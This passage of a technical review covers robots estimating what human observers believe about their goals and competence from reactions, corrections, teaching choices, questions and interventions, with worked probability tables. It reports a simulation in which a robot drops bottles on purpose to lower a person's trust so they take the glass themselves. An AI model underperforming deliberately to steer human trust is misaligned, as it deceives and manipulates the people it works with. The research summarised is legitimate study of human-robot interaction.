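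Noise makes a startle much weaker evidence, but it doesn't affect what the robot can learn from a calm observer. Sudden speed would do the same if it startles people regardless of direction. Inattention weakens the evidence from calm but not from a startle, since only someone who saw the turn can be startled by it. An imperfect detector weakens both kinds of evidence. A designer choosing between a quieter robot and a better camera could use a table like this to compare the benefits.

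The observer may also be reacting to something other than the robot. *When Success Is Surprising* (2025) followed up the experiments on teachers and students with larger groups. Children aged six to eight again took the teacher's surprise as a clue to who was better, but relied on it much less when the teacher was surprised at an irrelevant event. A robot would need to make the same distinction. It could check where the observer was looking and when the reaction began, though timing is not always reliable. Cui and colleagues point out that people react after a variable delay, and sometimes before the event because they see it coming.

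Even a clear expression can have several meanings. Cui and colleagues note that a smile may express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. People may hide their surprise to be polite, just as Asaba and colleagues say they may withhold honest feedback. Someone who knows that the robot adapts to their reactions could also exaggerate them to influence it.

Some people are also jumpier than others. The robot could allow for this by splitting each observer type into a calm version and a jumpy one, with different probabilities of a startle. It would soon assign a person who jumps at everything to the jumpy versions and give less weight to their next startle. This split doubles the number of types, and it helps only after the robot has seen several reactions from the same person.

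A simpler remedy is to ask the observer. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot arm that watches the user's face and listens to what they say. If more than half of a four-second stretch of video looks like a reaction to an error, the robot checks whether it was moving then or in the previous three seconds. If not, it ignores the reaction. Otherwise it pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" When the user reports no problem, the program temporarily raises its threshold, so it adjusts somewhat to people with expressive faces.

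The researchers tested the arm with 28 people on an assembly task and a packing task. For half of them, the robot could only wait for the user to report an error. For the other half, it also watched for reactions, and it detected errors faster and users rated it more favourably. It worked on the packing task even though the researchers had trained the face model only on reactions from an assembly task. By asking its question, the robot can learn whether something went wrong, but not what the user had expected. To learn that, it could ask before moving where the user thinks it will go, because seeing the move would probably change the user's answer.

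## What corrections, teaching choices and questions reveal

A person who moves a robot's arm by hand gives the robot more information than one who laughs or jumps. The direction of the movement shows what the person wants. The decision to step in also shows something about what they expected, because someone who thought the robot was about to do the right thing would normally leave it alone. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald point out in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) that most systems that learn from corrections use only where and how the person moves the robot, not the decision to step in.

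Suppose a robot is carrying a box to either A or B. A person wants it to go to one of these destinations and expects it to go to the same one or the other, and at the start all four combinations are equally likely. If the person expects the robot to go to the destination they don't want, they push it towards the one they do want with probability 0.8. If they expect it to go where they want, the push is unnecessary, but they still make it with probability 0.05.

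| Person wants | Person expects | Before | After a push towards A | After no push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| A | A | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| B | A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.41 |

From the push, the robot can infer that the person wants it to go to A and, very probably, that they expected it to go to B. If the robot was already going to A, it learns nothing new about its task, but it does learn that its behaviour was misleading. If nobody pushes, the robot still can't tell which destination the person wants, but the probability that they expect it to go where they want rises from 0.50 to 0.83. A robot that already knows the person wants A can therefore take the absence of a push as evidence that they expect it to go there.

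### Corrections

*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) describes how robots can learn from a human supervisor's needless corrections. The robots can avoid obstacles by themselves, but the supervisor sometimes steps in even though a robot has detected the obstacle. The proposed program uses past interventions to estimate how the supervisor thinks the robots move and how large the obstacles seem, and then infers which situations the supervisor regards as safe. The robots stay within those limits. With an idealised supervisor, needless interventions would approach zero as the estimate improved. However, the robots would be accommodating the supervisor's mistake, and the supervisor might never find out that they could have managed alone.

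The moment at which someone steps in is also informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald trained a neural network to predict when people will correct a robot arm, given its path and the goal they have in mind. Bayes' rule then turns a correction at time t into evidence about the goal:

P(g | t, path) ∝ P(t | g, path)

when all goals are equally likely at the start. Timing helped the program infer the goal from the first part of a correction, but did little to help it learn exactly where an object should go. The program has no separate variable for what the person expected the robot to do, so it uses timing only to infer what they want.

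To separate the two, a robot needs to know how often people step in when they should and when they needn't. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, measured this with 60 people. Each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape in the matching hole. The researchers programmed the arm to succeed in either 25% or 75% of attempts if left alone. It took either a direct route, a route that revealed its target early, or a misleading route. Each of the six combinations had ten participants. They believed that the arm was learning from their corrections, but it was following a fixed plan.

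| Reported average | Arm programmed to succeed 25% of the time | Arm programmed to succeed 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of uncorrected attempts that were failures | 4.1% | 7.1% |

The researchers had predicted the opposite of the first two rows because they expected people to trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The timing results fit this explanation. When the arm took a direct or revealing route, people corrected the competent arm earlier, with 14% to 16% of its path left, compared with 4% to 5% for the incompetent one. The type of route had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether to step in.

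But the three rows of the table are inconsistent. The less competent arm would have failed in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, about 26% of the attempts they left alone should have been failures, not 4.1%. For the competent arm, the share should have been about 1%, not 7.1%. Swapping the two column headings gives about 4% and 9%, much closer to the reported figures. Averaging over participants could explain a small discrepancy but hardly one this large, so the two conditions may have been swapped in the analysis. If they were, people missed more failures by the competent robot, as the researchers first predicted, and the timing results could be reversed too. Someone would need to check the raw data before using either version in a robot.

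The study also recorded what the arm was about to do, but not what participants expected it to do. Someone who let a failure happen may have expected a success, or may have seen the failure coming and decided not to bother intervening. Holding back can also be a way of teaching. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) found that people teaching a robot sometimes plan only to watch, either to make it more independent or to test what it has learned.

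### Re-teaching what the agent already knows

A teacher's choice of example reveals both the lesson and what the teacher thinks the learner still needs. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) describes a person teaching a robot (the agent) to sort cards by colour, with red cards in pile 1. The robot makes a statement after each card. If it chooses its statements only to gain information, it may start talking about pile 3 while the teacher is still concentrating on pile 1. The teacher may then conclude that the robot hasn't learned where red cards go, and keep teaching a rule it already knows.

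Suppose the robot is certain that red cards belong in pile 1, and the teacher has just played three more red cards in a row. The robot considers three equally likely types of teacher, with illustrative probabilities of playing red each time. It then says, "I know reds belong in pile 1", and the teacher plays a fourth red card.

| Type of teacher | Chance of playing red | Weight at the start | Weight after three red cards | Weight after the statement and a fourth red card |
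|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the robot knows about red | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Thinks the robot has not understood | 0.7, or 0.2 after the statement | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Prefers typical examples, whatever the robot knows | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

After three red cards, the robot should suspect that the teacher has misjudged it, but the teacher may just prefer typical examples. The statement helps the robot tell which, because a teacher who had misjudged the robot should change their mind after hearing it, while one who prefers typical examples should keep choosing them. If the teacher had then switched to another colour, the probability of a misunderstanding would have risen to 0.75.

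Long repetition also suggests that the teacher thinks the robot is a poor learner. A teacher who thought the robot learned from every card would expect it to understand after one or two. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni call this *perceived rationality*, and it affects the lesson in two ways. The teacher may interpret the robot's statements more or less sensibly, and may also believe that the robot interprets the cards more or less sensibly. They cite earlier evidence that some teachers ignore what a learner says and work through the cards systematically. In their 2025 proposal, which reports no results, the robot would choose between several noisily rational models of how the teacher interprets its statements, and would add "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if" to prevent misunderstandings.

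### Feedback triggered by a misunderstanding

The 2026 study by Callaghan and colleagues tests a developed version of this idea using cards that vary in colour, fill, number and shape, with three possible values for each. A rule assigns one value of a single feature to each of two bins, for example red to bin 1 and blue to bin 2. Cards with the third value, here green, can go in either bin. The teacher places cards one at a time, and the program responds to each with a statement, until the teacher decides that the program has learned the rule. If the teacher is wrong, the lesson resumes.

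The program can model two biases in the teacher's reasoning. Reliance on resemblance affects what the teacher thinks the program learns from a card, and leads teachers to neglect cards that would eliminate other rules. *Confirmation bias* affects how the teacher interprets what the program says. A teacher with this bias expects the program to talk about the rule being taught, and may mistake a statement about diamonds for a sign of confusion.

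For each teacher type m and each part of a rule φ, such as "red goes in bin 1", the program calculates a gap:

gap_m(φ) = |b(φ) − b̂_m(φ)|

Here b(φ) is the program's own probability for φ, and b̂_m(φ) is the probability a teacher of type m thinks the program assigns to φ. The program multiplies the gap by both probabilities and averages the result over the teacher types. If this score exceeds a threshold, the program tells the teacher which point it has noticed and which other possibilities remain. For example, it may acknowledge that the teacher seems to be teaching a rule about shape, and add that a rule about fill is still possible. Otherwise, it makes a single statement about its uncertainty.

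If the program is certain of φ, the formula as printed oddly gives the highest score when the teacher thinks the program is 50% sure. The score falls to zero if the teacher thinks the program has ruled φ out, even though that would be the worst misunderstanding.

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, after removing three who had misunderstood the task and two whose software had failed. Each person taught three learners, in varying orders. One, the second-order learner, used the method above. The other two were controls with no model of the teacher, so they could report only their own uncertainty. To make the amount of feedback comparable, the researchers sometimes had the controls make two such statements at once. One control did this whenever the second-order model would have detected a gap, and the other did it at random times. Comparing the two controls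 isolates the effect of timing, and comparing the first control with the second-order learner isolates the effect of what the learner said.

The researchers scored each card by how much the learner could learn from it, as a share of what it could have learned from the best available card. After a single statement, which had the same form for all three learners, people chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for the random control (p < 0.0006). They also chose more informative cards for the control with matched timing than for the random control (p < 0.025), though this difference would not be significant after a simple correction for three comparisons. After two statements, cards for the second-order learner were more informative than those for either control (p < 0.0025 and p < 0.003). People also rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, at 3.62 against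 3.14 for each control.

These results suggest that both the timing and the content of the feedback helped. However, only the second-order learner acknowledged what the teacher seemed to be teaching. A learner that did this at the same moments, using only the latest cards and no estimate of the teacher's beliefs, might have worked just as well.

The effect on the lessons was small. People placed somewhat fewer cards with the second-order learner than with the matched control before ending the lesson successfully (p < 0.044), but the comparison across all three learners was not significant (p < 0.082). Session time, thinking time and confidence did not differ significantly. The study's most direct measure of whether teachers knew what the learner had learned was the number of cards they placed after the learner already knew the rule. This number did not differ significantly either, although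 teachers could earn a bonus for stopping promptly. Many participants could not tell the learners apart, and Callaghan and colleagues think the task may have been too simple to show larger benefits.

### Users who anticipate how a system learns

Users of a search program don't usually choose which examples it asks about, but they can still steer it with their answers. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) consider a program that tries to find a target word by asking whether other words are relevant to it. A literal user judges each word separately, while a planning user also considers what the program will ask next and may say yes to a poor match because it will lead the program in the right direction. In one example, the program asks about an option with only a 6% chance of being relevant. The best answer for a planning user is still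 yes, because it makes the program more likely to try a better option nearby.

For a user who plans one question ahead, the program assumes

P(answer y) ∝ exp(β × V(y))

where V(y) is the expected relevance of the next word if the user answers y. This is the noisily rational formula again, with answers in place of movements. Since the program can't know in advance whether someone plans, it mixes this model with the literal one and learns the proportions from the answers.

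In simulations, a program that expected a planning user did much worse when the user was literal, while the mixture did about as well as the correct model for either type. Peltola and colleagues then asked ten university students and researchers to help the program find each of 20 target words, with 15 questions per word. The mixture found relevant words more efficiently than a program that took every answer literally, a difference that was significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01). The mixture had no such advantage with simulated literal users, so this is some evidence that people steer the program. But the study was small, and the participants may have followed a strategy that neither model describes.

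This is a limited second-order model. The program assumes that a planning user knows exactly how it will choose its next question and believes that the program takes answers literally. It therefore can't detect a user who steers it badly because they misunderstand how it works.

### What the agent's own questions convey

A learner's questions also affect what its teacher thinks it knows. *Here's What I've Learned* describes a robot that knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The robot shows the teacher two ways of doing the job and asks which is better. To learn as much as possible about height, it may compare a low path that ends in a neat stack with a high path that doesn't. The teacher may then conclude that the robot is unsure about stacking too.

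The paper models this inference by summarising the robot's knowledge as z, a list of the average and the spread of each feature in the behaviour the robot has learned. A small spread means that the robot is sure. The probability that a robot with knowledge z asks question Q is

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

where μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and spread of the features across the options it shows. People thus expect a robot to vary what it is unsure about and keep the rest constant.

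For example, suppose the robot's question shows one path that stacks the dishes perfectly (distance 0 from the stack) and one that misses by 1 unit. The average distance and the spread are both 0.5. These values match a robot that is unsure about stacking, but their squared distance from the values for a robot that knows where to stack (both 0) is 0.5. If the two robots otherwise choose from similar questions, each such question multiplies the odds that the robot is unsure by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Three of them would raise an observer's probability that the robot is unsure from 50% to 82%, even if the robot knew where to stack.

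In the paper's solution, the robot chooses the question that maximizes its information gain plus λ times the probability it expects the person to give to the true z, where λ sets how much being understood matters. In an online survey, 50 people correctly inferred which features a robot was unsure about just from questions chosen to reveal this. But in simulations, a robot that chose questions only to reveal its knowledge learned about as slowly as one that asked random questions.

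The combined method did better in two studies with ten people each. In the first, participants found its questions easier and more revealing than those of a robot that only sought information, though the two robots' final behaviour matched their wishes about equally well (p = 0.233). In the second, participants could stop teaching when they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. People teaching the combined robot stopped after about six, while those teaching the information-seeking robot went on to the maximum of twelve. The samples are small, but the difference is large and appears in people's behaviour as well as their ratings. A robot with a correction step could also learn from people's decision to continue, because those who keep answering questions after it knows what they want probably think it doesn't.

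### "Why did you not do X?"

People's questions can reveal what they expected. Someone who asks a robot why it didn't turn right has named an alternative to what it did. Philosophers and psychologists call the alternative the *foil* and the actual event the *fact*. *A User-Centred Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) defines the foil as the event the person expected that did not happen. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) notes that people typically ask for explanations when a robot's plan differs from the one they expected.

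In the running example, the robot is at a fork on its way to A. A neutral observer would have given a right turn a probability of 0.35, and one who expected B would have given it 0.79. The robot turns left, and the observer asks, "Why didn't you turn right?" If the chance that an observer asks this is proportional to the probability they gave a right turn, the robot's probability that the observer expected B rises from 0.50 to 0.69. As with a startle, the robot must calculate the likelihood of the question from the observer's beliefs before the turn.

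Contrastive "why" questions seem to be common. They made up 89.9% of the questions that users asked about a program's plans in a study reported in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). Most were about something the plan included, so users often didn't state the alternative they had in mind. When they asked about a missing action, they were more likely to name the action that had taken its place. The paper concludes that users probably had a plan of their own in mind.

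A planner can try to reconstruct that plan by adding the foil as a requirement and solving the problem again. This gives the best plan that includes a right turn, but only according to the robot's own model of the world. The observer may have expected a right turn because they thought the robot was going to B, because they didn't know the corridor on the right was blocked, or because they thought the robot could climb the stairs there. The robot can't tell which from the question alone, and explaining why it prefers A won't help someone who is wondering about the stairs.

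Unstated foils are harder still. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks at all. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) studied how people infer an unstated foil. About 50 participants read 15 short stories, each followed by a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of about 50 judged what would happen next, which alternative was closest to what had happened, and what could have happened instead.

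The last of these judgements predicted the chosen foils best (r = 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what would happen next). The event can change which alternative seems natural. If Frank is in a hot room and wants cooler air, readers may expect him to do something about it. Once they learn that Sally opened the window, the obvious alternative is that she could have turned on the air conditioning.

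If askers choose foils in the same way, they may have thought of the alternative only after the robot moved. A robot that treated their "why" questions as evidence of what they expected would then overestimate how strongly they had expected that alternative. But the participants were interpreting other people's questions, so the study doesn't show what askers expected. To find out, researchers could record people's predictions before a robot moves and compare them with the questions they ask afterwards.

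## Estimating how competent the observer thinks the agent is

When a robot heading for A moves towards B, an observer may think that its goal is B, or that its goal is A and it moved towards B by mistake. Which explanation the observer chooses depends on the robot's *perceived competence*, which is how able the observer thinks it is. The robot therefore has to estimate the observer's beliefs about its goal and its competence together.

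Suppose the observer starts with four equally likely hypotheses, in which the robot wants either A or B and is either skilled or clumsy. The robot then moves towards B.

| Hypothesis | Chance of a move towards B | Belief after the move, goal unknown | Belief after the move, goal known to be A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, wants A | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Clumsy, wants A | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Skilled, wants B | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
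| Clumsy, wants B | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |

An observer who doesn't know the goal now gives A a probability of only 0.25, but still gives "skilled" 0.50. An observer who knows that the goal is A can revise only their estimate of the robot's skill, so the probability they give "skilled" falls from 0.50 to 0.20. These numbers fit the noisily rational formula if the clumsy robot's β is a little under a fifth of the skilled one's, so perceived competence here is the β that the observer attributes to the robot.

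The unchanged 0.50 is somewhat misleading because the observer's beliefs about the robot's goal and skill are now linked. The observer thinks the robot is 60% likely to be skilled if it wants B, but only 20% likely if it wants A. Suppose the robot now announces that it is going to A, and the observer believes it. The observer's belief in its skill drops to 0.20, although the robot hasn't moved again. A robot that stored the two beliefs as separate numbers would expect the announcement to correct the observer's belief about its goal without changing the observer's belief about its skill.

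An observer can also learn about competence without knowing the goal. If the robot's next move is back towards A, the observer's belief in A returns to 0.50, but the belief in its skill falls to 0.27, because wavering looks clumsy under either goal. If the robot continues towards B, the belief in its skill rises to 0.61. A robot that keeps moving in the wrong direction can therefore look quite competent to an observer who doesn't know its goal.

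### Do people separate ability from aims?

Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, asked 400 people online to decide whether to let a simulated drone act on its own. Half believed that the drone was a robot, and half believed that another person was choosing its destinations. In fact, a program made the choices for both groups. The drone was either capable or incapable, and it either took risks to find more targets or avoided them. The capable drone always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded 66% of the time in thunderstorms. The incapable drone succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms.

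Participants saw five search missions. In each, they predicted where the drone would go and whether it would succeed, then either let it decide or gave up points to take control. After seeing the outcome, they rated its ability, its risk tolerance and their overall trust in it.

On average, participants rated the ability of the capable drones at 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of the less capable ones at 0.29. But 22.5% of those who watched the less capable, cautious drone in the robot group judged it highly capable, as did 52.5% in the group that believed a person was in charge (counting only those who also recognised its caution). Xie and colleagues point out that a cautious drone chooses easier missions and so succeeds more often. An observer who overlooks what the drone is trying to do can therefore overrate its ability.

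Among the 200 people in the robot group, inferred capability (b = 0.42) and inferred intention (b = 0.18) each predicted reported trust. A capability rating 10 points higher on a 100-point scale was associated with about 4 more points of trust, compared with about 2 for intention. But people gave all three ratings at the same time, so someone who just liked the drone may have rated it higher on every scale.

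Trust alone did not determine whether people delegated. Xie and colleagues compared statistical models using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and gives better models lower scores. A model with only the trust rating scored 82 points worse than one that also included capability, intention and the participant's own preferences. Removing intention from the full model worsened its score by 84 points, compared with 39 for removing capability. So intention mattered more for the decision, although capability had been the stronger predictor of trust. If a drone seemed to prefer risky missions, people who shared that preference were more willing to delegate to it, and cautious people were less willing.

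Participants then judged the drone on a mapping task, which needed the same skill as searching, and on a firefighting task, which needed a different skill but involved similar risks. Their capability ratings changed less for mapping (by 0.14 on average, against 0.17 for firefighting), and their intention ratings changed less for firefighting (by 0.16, against 0.22 for mapping). The differences are small, but they suggest that a robot should estimate its perceived competence separately for each skill.

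### Counting what the observer has seen

The parameter β describes how well an agent chooses its moves, but an agent can also choose correctly and fail to carry out the move, for example by dropping what it is holding. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) separates choosing well from succeeding by giving every action its own probability of success. In the experiment, a person and a robot filled a shopping list together. The robot couldn't pick up small sweets, and the person couldn't pick up a corrosive cleaner. A person who never sees the robot take any sweets might conclude that the robot doesn't think sweets are on the list. Similarly, Lee and colleagues warn that a robot that ignores people's limitations may misjudge their goals.

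The robot estimates how able the person thinks it is by counting the results they have seen:

perceived chance of success = successes / (successes + failures)

Both counts start above zero to represent what the person expected beforehand. If each starts at one, three successes and one failure give an estimated success rate of 4/6, or about 0.67. The planner adds a reward for bringing this estimate closer to the robot's true success rate, which encourages the robot to reveal its limits, for example by hovering over the sweets without picking them up.

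Lee and colleagues recruited 28 people and excluded four for an inconsistent answer. Half of the recruits worked with this robot and half with one that inferred the shopping list but had no model of anyone's abilities. Teams with the first robot scored higher over the last three of five rounds (p = 0.002). These participants also reported more trust in their robot (p = 0.037), but answers to the other three survey questions did not differ significantly. The first robot modelled the person's abilities as well as its own reputation, so we can't tell from the study which of these helped. The robot's count is a prediction step without a correction step, because the robot assumes that the person noticed every result and drew the obvious conclusion.

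With only two possible outcomes, this kind of counting is equivalent to updating a *Beta distribution*, a curve over possible success rates whose shape depends on the two counts. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) describes this rule as a common way to model trust between computer systems. But people don't weigh successes and failures equally, so *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) gives failures more weight when it adapts the distribution to a person's trust in a robot. It infers each person's parameters starting from values typical of a population.

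Suppose a success adds 1 to the first count and a failure adds 2 to the second, with both counts starting at 2. Trust starts at 0.50. One success raises it to 0.60, while one failure lowers it to 0.33. After ten successes it is 0.86, and a failure then lowers it only to 0.75. The model thus reproduces how trust tends to stabilize as experience accumulates.

People differ in how their trust changes. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) finds three types of trust dynamics and builds a model to predict a person's type. A robot could use such predictions as starting weights for its observer types when it meets someone new. People also learn about a robot from others. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams, in which each person adjusts their trust after comparing it with the trust a teammate reports. It assumes that teammates report honestly. Without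 an extension like this, the count would be wrong for a person who has only heard about the robot's failures.

Young children can also keep track of what others have seen them do. In *Young children infer and manage what others think about them*, Asaba and Gweon (2022) tested three- and four-year-olds with toys that the experimenters secretly controlled. In the first experiment, 70 children failed to start a toy in front of one adult and then succeeded in front of another. When an experimenter asked which adult thought the child could make the toy go, 74% chose the one who had seen them succeed. When she asked which adult she should tell that the child could do this, 69% chose the one who had seen them fail.

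Those children may only have wanted to avoid telling the second adult something she already knew. In the next experiment, an adult watched the child fail twice with one toy, then either left before the child succeeded or stayed to see it. She never saw anyone use the other toy. The child then chose which toy to show her. If she had missed the success, 54% of children chose the toy she had seen them fail with, compared with 29% if she had seen them succeed. These figures come from a repeat with 100 children. The first run, which included five-year-olds, gave almost the same result.

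The later experiments provide weaker evidence. When the adult already knew how both toys worked, 69% of 32 children wanted her to hear about their success with the toy they had failed on in front of her (p = 0.05). In a repeat with 50 children, 62% did, which was not significantly above chance. The last experiment tested whether children care more about correcting an unflattering mistake than a flattering one. An adult mistook another drawing for the child's, and the child could then draw with her or play with blocks. More children chose to draw when the other drawing was worse than their own (42%) than when it was better (25%), but the difference was not significant across all 64 children. It was significant among the four-year-olds (p = 0.029) and in an exploratory analysis that excluded 21 children, mostly because of how other children had rated their drawings.

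The children had to separate what they knew about themselves from what the adult had seen, as a robot must in the prediction step. In *Children selectively demonstrate their competence to a puppet*, Asaba, Li and colleagues (2022) found similar behaviour in four-year-olds. Working backwards from a reaction may be harder. In *When Success Is Surprising*, children aged four and five, unlike older ones, could not infer someone's competence from another person's surprise. But that task was about other people's abilities, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

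### Inferring trust from interventions

A robot can correct its count by watching when people take over. Most programs that do this estimate *trust*, a single number for how willing someone is to rely on the robot. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes one called OPTIMo, which he and Gregory Dudek had introduced the year before. It keeps a probability for each level of trust between 0 and 1, and its update has roughly this form:

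P_new(t) ∝ P(intervention | t) × Σ_t′ P(t | t′, performance) × P_old(t′)

The sum is a prediction step, in which the robot's recent performance shifts the person's trust from its old level t′ to a new level t. The first factor is a correction step based on whether the person intervenes, which is more likely when trust is low. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) notes that OPTIMo can also use people's direct ratings of their trust and their reports that it has risen or fallen.

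Xu collected data from 21 robotics researchers who supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads, forest paths and coastlines. They could take over steering at any time. They pressed buttons to report changes in their trust and rated their trust after each of ten short sessions. They were told to judge the drone's performance and assume its intentions were fine, so their ratings come close to measuring perceived competence. Xu also recorded when the drone had to switch to a new target, since a supervisor may steer at that point without having lost trust.

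The share of time people spent steering was closely related to their trust ratings, more so than the drone's failures were (p = 0.08). Differences between people also mattered. An earlier model by Xu, which used other people's data to predict how an event would change a new person's trust, could be off by up to 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1 in 95% of cases. OPTIMo therefore trains a separate model for each person, and Xu reports that it predicted trust ratings more accurately than several existing methods.

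Participants in his study went through the same scenarios twice. Their trust ratings differed significantly the second time, but how much they intervened did not (p = 0.14). Some changes in trust may therefore be hard to detect from what people do.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) uses an estimate of trust to plan a robot's actions. The robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The team gains 1 point if the robot succeeds with a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If the robot drops the object, the team loses nothing for a bottle, 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. The team scores zero for an object if the person intervenes.

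Trust θ runs from 1 to 7 and changes after each outcome e:

θ_new = k_e × θ + c_e + random noise

The constants k_e and c_e depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, failed or was interrupted. Chen and colleagues learned them from 222 people online, who rated their trust after every step. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, especially when it had been high. A second rule converts trust into q, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with the object, and then into a decision:

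P(let the robot carry on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

V = q × (points for success) + (1 − q) × (points for failure)

This is the noisily rational formula for a choice between an option worth V and one worth zero. It fitted the data only slightly better than a version in which q never changes (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), despite having at least three more parameters.

Since trust is hidden, the planner treats the task as a POMDP and updates its estimate of trust from the person's decisions. It started with the bottles, where people had little reason to intervene, and left the glass until they trusted the robot more. A planner that ignored trust picked up the glass first. In tests where the robot always succeeded, the trust-based planner scored higher with 201 people online (p = 0.006) and with 20 people and a real robot (p = 0.004). Online, people intervened 54% less often on the can and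 31% less often on the glass.

The tests show that the plan worked, but they are weaker evidence for the trust estimates, because a robot that always took the bottles first, without estimating anything, might have done as well. Chen and colleagues also found that successes affected trust more when they came early. Their update does not track how much the person has already seen, whereas a Beta model does this through its counts.

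In another simulation, the robot failed with the glass 90% of the time. It reached for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person let it carry on, it dropped the bottles on purpose so that they would take the glass themselves. This strategy scored better on average than maximising trust (−1.36 points against −1.65). It relies on trust being a single number, so that dropping a bottle lowers the person's trust in the robot's handling of every object. The person ends up judging its handling of glasses more accurately but underestimating how well it handles bottles.

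*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) also treats trust as a hidden state and updates it based on human takeovers and how the robot handles incidents along the way.

### Where reliance misleads

People may leave a task to a robot for reasons that have little to do with its competence. Chen and colleagues' formula can show how much this matters. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that a person expects it to succeed 50% of the time or 90% of the time. The table gives the chance that the person lets the robot carry on in each case, and what the robot should conclude from the person's decision.

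| Situation | Chance of letting it carry on: expects 50% | Chance of letting it carry on: expects 90% | Probability of "expects 90%" if they let it | Probability of "expects 90%" if they step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Can of fish | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Wine glass | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Wine glass, person too busy to step in half the time | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
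| Wine glass, person expects to lose 3 points by doing it themselves | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

The robot learns almost nothing about a person's trust when they let it take a bottle, because they lose nothing if it fails. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, people let the robot take the bottles even when their trust was low. Whether they let it take the glass reveals much more, but only if the robot knows how much they would mind the glass breaking. The participants were told how many points each outcome was worth, but a robot in someone's kitchen would have to guess how much the person minds.

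A heavy workload makes it harder to interpret a person's decision to leave the robot alone. If half the time they are too busy to step in, the 0.95 drops to 0.64. An intervention is as informative as before, because the person can only intervene when they have time.

Self-confidence matters because people compare the robot with themselves. Xie and colleagues cite Lee and Moray, who found that operators relied on a machine more when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. Someone with shaky hands may let the robot take the glass even if they doubt its grip. If they step in anyway, they almost certainly expect the robot to do badly.

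People's stated trust can also be a poor guide to how much they rely on an agent. Xie and colleagues' participants reported more trust when they believed that a person was directing the drone, but they did not delegate significantly more often (p = 0.32). The relation between competence and intervention is also uncertain, because the figures are inconsistent in the study of people correcting a more or less competent robot arm.

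A person may also take over from a robot they consider capable because they think it is going to the wrong place. A single trust score would fall whether the person doubted the robot's ability or its goal, so the robot wouldn't know whether to demonstrate its skill or explain its goal. Before each decision, Xie and colleagues asked where the drone would go and whether it would succeed there. Asking both questions could help separate the two explanations. If a robot is going to A but the observer expects it to go to B and get there, the robot should state its goal. If it has just moved towards B by mistake, it should also explain the mistake, or the observer may decide that it is clumsy.

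## Motion that shows its goal: legibility and predictability

A robot can often make its goal clear through its motion. It can simulate what an observer would infer from each possible move, then choose one that leads to the right inference. This is the best-known use of a simulated observer, and much of the work on it concerns robot arms reaching for objects.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is *legible* if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. It is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. The journal version, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), compares legible motion to the careful handwriting people use in a note for someone else,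 and predictable motion to the usual handwriting they use in a diary.

In the running example, suppose the robot heading to A can go straight, veer left, or swerve sharply left.

| First move | Chance if the robot wants A | Chance if it wants B | Neutral observer's belief in A | Belief in A of an observer who expected B | Surprisal for someone who knows the goal is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veer left | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.32 bits |
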